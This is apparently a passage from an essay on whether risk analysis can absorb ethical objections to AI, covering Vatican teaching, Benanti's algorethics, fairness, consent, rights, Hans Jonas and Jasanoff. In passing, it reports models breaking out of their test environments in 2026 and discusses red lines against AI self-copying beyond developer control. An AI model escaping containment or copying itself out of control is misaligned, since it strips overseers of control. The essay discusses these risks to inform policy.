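Pope Francis used the phrase "technocratic paradigm" for the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo warns that AI could entrench this way of thinking, and that people must never become statistics or cogs in a machine. He argues that meeting one human need does not make up for neglecting another, since no amount of food satisfies a person's need for love. An AI economy could therefore make everyone richer and still dehumanise them by leaving them without power over their own lives.

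The Vatican objects to using people's past behaviour to deny them the chance to change. Suppose a parole board uses an AI system that gives each of 100 prisoners an 80% chance of reoffending, and 80 of them would reoffend if released. A risk analyst would find no error in the score, but if the board refuses parole to all 100, it also keeps in prison the 20 who would not have reoffended. If it releases all 100, 80 people will commit new crimes. The objection shows that an accurate prediction isn't enough to decide what the board should do, though the objection isn't enough to decide it either.

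The Vatican also warns of "digital reductionism", in which people set aside whatever they can't compute and eventually forget it. For example, a count of deaths and dollars would leave out the wrong that the false tip to the Philadelphia police did to victims' families. An analyst could score such wrongs separately, though the Vatican would probably doubt that a number could express them.

Idolatry is another harm that doesn't depend on a malfunction. The Vatican fears that people will turn to AI for meaning and treat it as something greater than themselves. It says they would really be worshipping humanity and become enslaved to their own work. An AI system that never made a mistake might be a more tempting idol than a faulty one. People who don't believe in God have no reason to accept the charge of idolatry, but they may still worry about relying on a machine for decisions they should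 make themselves.

The Vatican's account of responsibility also covers unintended consequences. The Vatican notes that developers often can't reconstruct how an AI system reached a result, and that the effects may appear only years later, which makes it hard to say who is to blame. It wants people to remain responsible at every stage, including those who merely use the system. A company that releases a model it doesn't understand could not, on this view, excuse itself by saying that nobody could have predicted what the model did. The Vatican also asks families, companies and governments to respond to new effects as they become clear. Like other kinds of monitoring, this helps only when there is time to respond.

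### Benanti's limits for machines

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, is concerned about both the size of the risk and the harm that occurs when AI works as intended. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he argues that people must not develop AI that would surpass human abilities without clear public consent and a broad scientific consensus that they can build it safely and keep control of it. He also wants binding international treaties with independent oversight.

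This puts the burden of proof on developers, but Benanti doesn't say how safe a system must be. Suppose 95% of specialists agreed that the chance of losing control was below 1%. Some people would call that a consensus that the system is safe, while others would object that the risk could still be a thousand times too high. To apply his condition, governments would have to choose a limit on the risk.

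No estimate would change Benanti's view that AI must never make lethal decisions, whether in war, justice or healthcare. Suppose soldiers hit the wrong target in 20 of every 1,000 attacks and an autonomous weapon in only 10. Benanti would still object to the weapon, because he thinks handing a lethal decision to a machine removes the decision's moral weight. This position is coherent, but its defenders would have to justify it to the people harmed by the soldiers' ten extra mistakes.

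Benanti also contrasts the "divine spark" of human intelligence with the output of computation. One reader replied below the essay that nobody knows what souls do, so lacking one doesn't limit what AI could become capable of. The reader is right to warn against drawing comfort from theology, but Benanti doesn't do so here. He wants restrictions because people might build systems they can't control.

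He is also known for "algorethics", the project of expressing ethical limits in a form machines can apply. In 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which adopted the term. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Call in 2023, and Buddhist leaders in 2024. Its principles include transparency, responsibility and reliability, but it sets no limit on the probability of a disaster.

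Benanti has proposed building doubt into machines, so that a system refers a decision to a person when it is uncertain whether it is respecting human values. For example, an AI agent that makes 10,000 payments a day might refer any payment for which it estimates the chance of a harmful mistake at above 1%. If 2% of payments exceed that limit, people have to check 200 a day. With a stricter limit of 0.1%, they might have to check 2,000, and they would probably start approving them without reading. Someone has to choose the limit, and that choice is a moral judgement expressed as a number. The agent also has to recognise its own uncertainty, because it will not refer a harmful payment that it wrongly rates as safe.

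Algorethics therefore accepts part of what critics of the technocratic paradigm distrust. It is compatible with their criticism if the rules in the machine are a minimum and people still judge what the rules leave out, but it conflicts with that criticism if a company treats following the rules as proof that it has behaved ethically.

### The cost of refusing to estimate

The forecasters' reply to Narayanan and Kapoor also applies to religious critics. People who refuse to estimate dangers still have to choose which ones to guard against. Suppose a government can fund only one of two safeguards. One would prevent a 1% chance of an accident that kills a million people, and the other a 0.01% chance of an attack that kills ten million. The first would save 10,000 lives in expectation, and the second 1,000. Officials who don't compare the probabilities may choose the second because the attack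 sounds worse, which would mean 9,000 more expected deaths. Riedener's "due care" seems to require the comparison, at least when there is evidence for the numbers.

Few of these critics would disagree. Scherz wants governments to analyse the risks of new technologies, and the Vatican welcomes AI models that forecast extreme weather and warn of public health emergencies. They object to the idea that a calculation can replace judgement about what is worth protecting. The reply is much weaker against that objection, because a better estimate of how often an autonomous weapon hits the wrong person doesn't show whether a machine should be choosing whom to kill.

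Calculation can also help people avoid responsibility. An executive who releases a dangerous model might say that the estimated risk was below the limit, and the analyst might say that the estimate came from experts simulated by an AI model. The Vatican quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev as writing that it is "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". A company could keep its estimates and still meet this criticism if a named person had to defend both the number and the decision to accept it.

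## Which ethical objections can a risk analysis take in?

Asking someone to defend a number and a decision separately assumes that people can keep the two apart, and many risk analysts think they can. Paté-Cornell holds that a risk analysis should rest on facts and ignore what the decision-maker wants, with preferences entering afterwards, when someone decides what to do. On this view, an executive who accepts a 1% risk and a critic who finds it intolerable can both use the same 1% estimate.

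Paté-Cornell's study of surgery patients shows why this is useful. It began with a worry that anaesthetists were abusing drugs or alcohol. She and her colleagues modelled how accidents develop from events such as a disconnected oxygen tube, and found that distraction and lack of competence among ordinary practitioners contributed more to the risk. They calculated that regularly recertifying anaesthetists would cut the risk to patients by 23 to 29%, and that supervising trainees better would cut it by 14%. If the original worry had shaped the estimates, hospitals might have spent money on drug tests instead.

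Values also affect the analysis itself, before any decision is made. Scientists usually demand strong evidence before they accept that an effect exists, because they consider a false alarm worse than a missed effect. Sven Ove Hansson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) that the priorities reverse when an aircraft engine may have a serious defect, since delaying a safe flight is better than flying with a bad engine. Analysts of an AI model have to choose between listing only proven dangers, as a scientist would, and including suspected ones, as an airline would. Their choice depends on which mistake they consider worse, but they can report the results both ways.

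Paté-Cornell also writes that there is no right or wrong attitude to risk. That is reasonable for a climber taking a personal risk, but much less convincing when a developer chooses a risk for everyone else, which is where most of the ethical objections start. She does say that whether a risk is acceptable depends on how people reached the decision as well as on the size of the risk. She also accepts that an analyst may lean towards caution when people's safety is at stake, and may have to guess how a group feels about a risk, though guessing what people would accept is different from asking them.

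### Fairness

Suppose two medical AI projects would each save 20 lives a year and cause 10 deaths through accidents. In the first, the people who might die are the patients who benefit. In the second, the accidents would happen in another country, where nobody can get the treatment. An analyst who only counts lives finds a net gain of 10 for each.

The analyst can distinguish the two projects by using distributional weights, which make a harm count for more or less depending on who suffers it. If a death among people who gain nothing counts three times, the first project still has a net gain of 10, but the second has a net loss of 10 (20 − 30). The analyst can report that the second project breaks even at a weight of 2 and leave others to argue about whether the right weight is higher or lower.

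Fairness also concerns how concentrated a risk is. In one of Hansson's examples, you must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so anyone who wants to minimise them must put one person in extreme danger. Many people would prefer to spread the risk. An analyst could allow for this by squaring each person's risk before adding, which gives 0.81 for the single person and a total of 0.01 for the hundred. But squaring can also give strange results, such as favouring exposing 8,000 people to a 1% chance each, with 80 expected deaths, over exposing one person to a 90% chance. A limit on any one person's risk may be simpler, though someone would have to choose the limit.

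The rights of people who are not yet born raise a similar problem. Many analysts discount the future, which means they count a harm for less the later it occurs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a million deaths a century from now count for about as much as 7,600 today. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk assessment*, gives discounting as an example of a technique that can assume an answer to an ethical question, in this case about the rights of future generations. An analyst can easily use a lower rate, or show how the answer changes with the rate.

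Giving some people's losses more weight makes less difference to the harm from human extinction, because everyone would die. The benefits of taking the risk are spread less evenly. Shareholders in AI companies and patients waiting for a cure may gain a lot from rapid progress, while a healthy teenager with no shares may gain less and has more years to lose. These differences don't show in a single total, but an analyst can report gains and losses for each group.

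### Consent

Throwing a brick at someone from a roof is morally different from throwing it off without looking, even if the chance of hitting someone is the same. Hansson uses a similar comparison to argue that ethics must judge the act of imposing a risk as well as the possible outcomes and their probabilities. That judgment depends on who creates the risk, what they intend, and whether the people exposed have accepted it.

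He proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right sometimes has exceptions. Without exceptions, nobody could drive through a town where anyone else lived. Driving can be acceptable because drivers put each other at risk and all get to use the roads, which is a fair exchange. More generally, exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to *her* advantage. A large benefit to society isn't enough, since each person exposed must be able to see what she gains from the system.

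AI developers have trouble meeting this standard. Hubinger, who works for a company that builds some of the most capable models, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, signed public letters in 2023 that warned of losing control of AI or of extinction. Most people cannot impose a similar risk on these developers in return, and would die in a catastrophe even if they had never used AI.

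Developers can reply that everyone stands to gain from new medicines and greater wealth. Economists can test whether such gains are large enough by looking at how much money people want in return for accepting a danger. Suppose people on average accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which scales up to $1 million for a 10% risk. Many people would refuse a 10% risk of death at that price, and people who would refuse the risk from AI have no way to do so. An analyst can estimate fair compensation, but paying it would not mean that people had agreed to the risk.

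Developers' stronger reply is that their rivals would build the same systems anyway. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% with a company in the race and 9.8% without it. The company is then responsible for 0.2 percentage points, which is still 16 million expected deaths. But suppose the company develops safeguards that others copy, and the risk would be 10.2% without it. Its work then makes everyone safer, and Hansson's standard might even count in its favour. So the objection partly depends on how much the company raises or lowers the risk, which an analyst could try to estimate. The company has an interest in believing that it lowers the risk, which is a good reason for someone else to make the estimate.

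Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, and Hansson thinks a society run this way would end in stalemate. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest expected value. John Rawls thought they would have no probabilities to use and would protect whoever ended up worst off. Imagined consent therefore leads back to the dispute over decision rules, and Hansson doubts that it helps with real risks, because real people know who they are.

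Voting, legislation and treaties are more practical than individual consent. They let a majority accept a risk on behalf of people who object, but those people have a say and can try to reverse the decision. Consent can then limit a risk analysis from outside, for example through a law that forbids training certain systems without a legislature's approval. For extinction risks, such consent would still be incomplete, because one country's legislature cannot consent for the rest of the world.

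### Dignity and rights

Some critics think a risk analysis should not weigh certain harms at all. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it. The law's preamble says that such practices contradict respect for human dignity, freedom, equality and democracy (*Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). An independent guide to the Act, also called *Prohibited AI Practices*, counts ten bans and says that no assessment, paperwork or consent can make a banned practice legal. Global Partners Digital (2026), which campaigns for similar limits worldwide, argues that these practices turn people into "objects of control".

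Treating a harm as a limit is different from giving it a very high cost. An analyst who puts a cost of €10 million on each violation of dignity will recommend a violation that earns €11 million. With a limit, the analyst first removes every option that crosses it and then compares the rest.

A company can still treat a limit as a cost. The maximum fine for breaking one of the EU's bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover. For a company with a turnover of €500 million, both come to €35 million. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €3.5 million, and a banned practice that earns €5 million looks profitable. The ban works as a limit only if the company obeys the law for its own sake, or if regulators can stop the practice as well as fine it.

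Even an absolute right leaves open whether it is wrong to do something that only might violate it. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how high the chance of violating someone's rights must be before taking that chance is itself a violation. For example, you have a right not to be killed by your neighbour, but your neighbour's driving slightly increases your chance of being killed. Nozick did not think that setting a minimum probability would solve the problem. People who believe in rights usually say that stealing even a penny violates them, and it is hard to explain why a probability can be too small to count if a theft can't be. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder concludes that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, but that an ethics based on rights still can't treat imposing risks as harmless.

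The problem is smaller when a ban covers a practice rather than a possible outcome. An inspector doesn't need to calculate any odds to find out whether a city is scoring its residents. But some of the EU's bans also depend on outcomes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the ban on manipulative AI, which applies when a technique "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* include a section on that condition, but someone still has to judge what "reasonably likely" means.

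Bans meant to prevent catastrophe mostly concern outcomes. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits to prevent "universally unacceptable risks". Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. An inspector can look for a stockpile of nerve gas, but a rule that no AI system may ever copy itself beyond its developer's control would be harder to verify. No developer could show that the chance is zero, and even three million tests in which the system never did so would support only an upper limit of about one in a million per use. Governments would have to decide whether that risk was acceptable. They could avoid part of the problem by banning an action instead, such as giving an AI agent access to its own stored parameters.

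Jackson and colleagues find that most proposed red lines still lack measurable thresholds. A company can promise never to release a model that gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, for example, and then decide for itself what "meaningful" means. Analysts can make a limit enforceable by giving it a measurable threshold, but they can't calculate which harms deserve a limit.

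### Responsibility and the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought people should not treat a danger to humanity as a neutral bet. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that technology had given people the power to destroy themselves, but their ability to predict its effects had not kept up. His rule was to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*).

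Jonas considered the survival of humanity the first responsibility, because there can be no other responsibilities without people. On his view, people may gamble with their own savings but not with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, adds that Jonas distrusted technology because people who act through it can lose sight of what they have caused and so believe themselves innocent.

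Jonas also thought people should learn to fear distant disasters. People fear their own violent death without effort but feel little about a disaster that would strike their great-grandchildren, so he wanted them to imagine such disasters in detail until the thought affected them. He believed this would also show them what they value, because people recognise what they don't want sooner than what they do want.

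Ordinary expected value calculations already include part of his rule. In the workshop draft *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Rendall (2017) gives the example of a doctor treating moderate acne. One drug will relieve it. Another has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug would probably turn out better, but the doctor should prescribe the first. The same reasoning applies to forecasts. If you are 60% confident in an expert who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and 40% confident in one who puts it at 10%, your overall estimate is about 4.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the expert you trust less.

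Jonas went further and would follow the worse forecast even if the hopeful one had equally good support. He did not say how large a benefit could outweigh it. But he limited the rule to well-grounded possibilities of disaster, as opposed to "mere fearful fantasies", and telling the two apart again requires a judgement about how likely the disaster is. Rendall would apply the rule only to a few dangers whose causes are well understood, such as nuclear war and climate change. People disagree about whether AI belongs with them. Those who would include it can point to the models that broke out of their test environments in 2026, while sceptics can reply that extinction would take many more steps.

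The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* argues that such warnings should not be rejected for being one-sided. It cites Jonas's defence that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be unjust to mock them later because things turned out well. That is a fair defence of the people who give warnings, but it would protect groundless warnings as well as sound ones. The rule also gives no guidance when every option might end humanity, a weakness it shares with strong forms of the precautionary principle.

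Jonas's politics drew harsher criticism. He suggested that it might take a well-meaning tyranny to make people live within nature's limits, and that leaders might have to deceive the public for its own good. Critics called him an eco-authoritarian. Dinneen replies that Jonas meant these passages themselves to frighten readers into changing voluntarily, before someone forces them to. Even if Dinneen is right, Jonas's work shows how concern for humanity's survival can become an excuse for misleading people.

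Paté-Cornell's separation of facts and preferences is valuable here. If a forecaster believes the risk is 1% but announces 10% to encourage caution, other people can't decide for themselves how cautious to be. A government that agrees with Jonas can keep the estimate at 1% and still demand much stronger safeguards than expected value alone would justify. Voters can then see that the extra caution is part of the government's decision, and object if they disagree.

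Jonas's concern for humanity's "essence" is harder to include. A future in which everyone survives but AI systems make all the important decisions might violate his rule. An analyst could add a scenario for it, but would first need to know what counts as losing that essence, and people don't agree on that.

### Who chooses what to count

In a companion encyclopedia entry, *Risk* (1998), Shrader-Frechette asks who should define a risk, who should evaluate it, and by which rules. The answers can change the result even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose one accident would kill 100 people with about ten years left to live, and another would kill 40 people with about sixty years left. The first is worse in deaths, but the second is worse in years of life lost (about 2,400 compared with 1,000), so whoever chooses the unit largely decides which accident to prevent.

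The public often measures risk differently from experts. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the League members and students estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an ordinary year than anything else on the list.

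Slovic found that much of the difference came from "dread", which people feel about dangers that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. The experts' rankings followed yearly deaths more closely. The public was considering more than deaths, so correcting its arithmetic would not have removed the disagreement. Analysts can include some of these concerns by scoring how voluntary and controllable each danger is. But dread can also mislead, as it did with the fear of anaesthetists on drugs. Human extinction caused by AI would score near the top on almost every feature that produces dread. That helps explain why people react so strongly to the idea, but their reaction is not evidence that extinction is likely.

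Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and politics, argued in a 2003 essay that predictive methods such as risk assessment make people overconfident. Analysts concentrate on what they can measure, and their air of objectivity can close a political debate too early. She wanted to supplement these methods with "technologies of humility", which are ways of bringing in what experts leave out. They focus on four matters:

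- **Framing:** what is the problem? A company may ask how to release a model safely, while the public asks whether it wants the model.
- **Vulnerability:** who would be hurt, and what do those people know about their own situation?
- **Distribution:** who gains and who loses?
- **Learning:** how do different groups explain what went wrong in the past?

An analyst could use the answers to add scenarios or break down the results. Jasanoff offers no procedure for resolving the disagreements that such discussions expose, so someone with authority still has to decide.

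Bareis and colleagues recently made a sharper version of this complaint about claims of extinction. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with weak support, and little discussion of who owns the infrastructure or how much power large technology companies have. They also describe how these ideas have influenced politics. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have made companies reduce the risks of models "not yet known to exist".

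The danger that an analysis focuses on also affects whose advice seems relevant. Governments that see a future superhuman system as the main danger will naturally consult the companies that might build it. If the main danger is software that wrongly cuts off welfare payments, the people who lost their payments have useful knowledge too. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people own, use and depend on AI today.

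Their evidence shows that talk of extinction has reached politicians, but it is weaker on whether that talk displaced work on present harms. The EU, for example, adopted its bans on social scoring and manipulation in 2024, the year after von der Leyen's speech. The review also covers only papers the researchers found in September 2024, so it leaves out the further evidence from the incidents of 2026. The complaint is strongest as a demand that analysts show present harms alongside possible future ones, so that the framing of the question doesn't hide either.

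Analysts have a good reply to much of the criticism about legitimacy. Everyone who makes decisions about AI chooses scenarios, units and acceptable levels of danger, including people who never write them down. When the choices are explicit, outsiders can challenge them. Kent could show that the collider limits allowed 120 expected deaths because the physicists had published a number. Critics can't make that kind of calculation when a board privately judges a risk "acceptable". Jackson and colleagues add that building a model exposes hidden assumptions and missing evidence even before anyone fills in the numbers. Paté-Cornell likewise wants any decision to ignore a rare but grave event to be explicit.

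The reply works only if people can challenge the numbers. SaferAI's experts each had to make 50 estimates for a single type of ransomware attack, and a residents' group or a small country would need specialists to check a model like that. Jackson and colleagues regard it as unsettled who should build and validate such models. If the companies pay for all the modelling, publishing the results may increase their influence. Governments could help by paying for independent models and giving critics access to the same data. Even then, a government would need some authority beyond the model to impose the risk on people who had read the numbers and still objected.

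| Objection | What analysts can include | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Weights for people who bear the risk without the benefit, limits on each person's risk, lower discount rates | Choosing the weights and limits |
| Consent | Gains and losses for each group, and how much each company adds to the risk | Permission from the people at risk or their representatives |
| Dignity and rights | Limits set by law, and the chance of crossing them | Which harms deserve a limit, and how small a chance is small enough |
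| Responsibility | Extra caution in the decision, without inflating the estimate | Whether anyone may gamble with humanity at all |
| Legitimacy | Published assumptions, rival scenarios and different units of harm | Who has the authority to choose among them |
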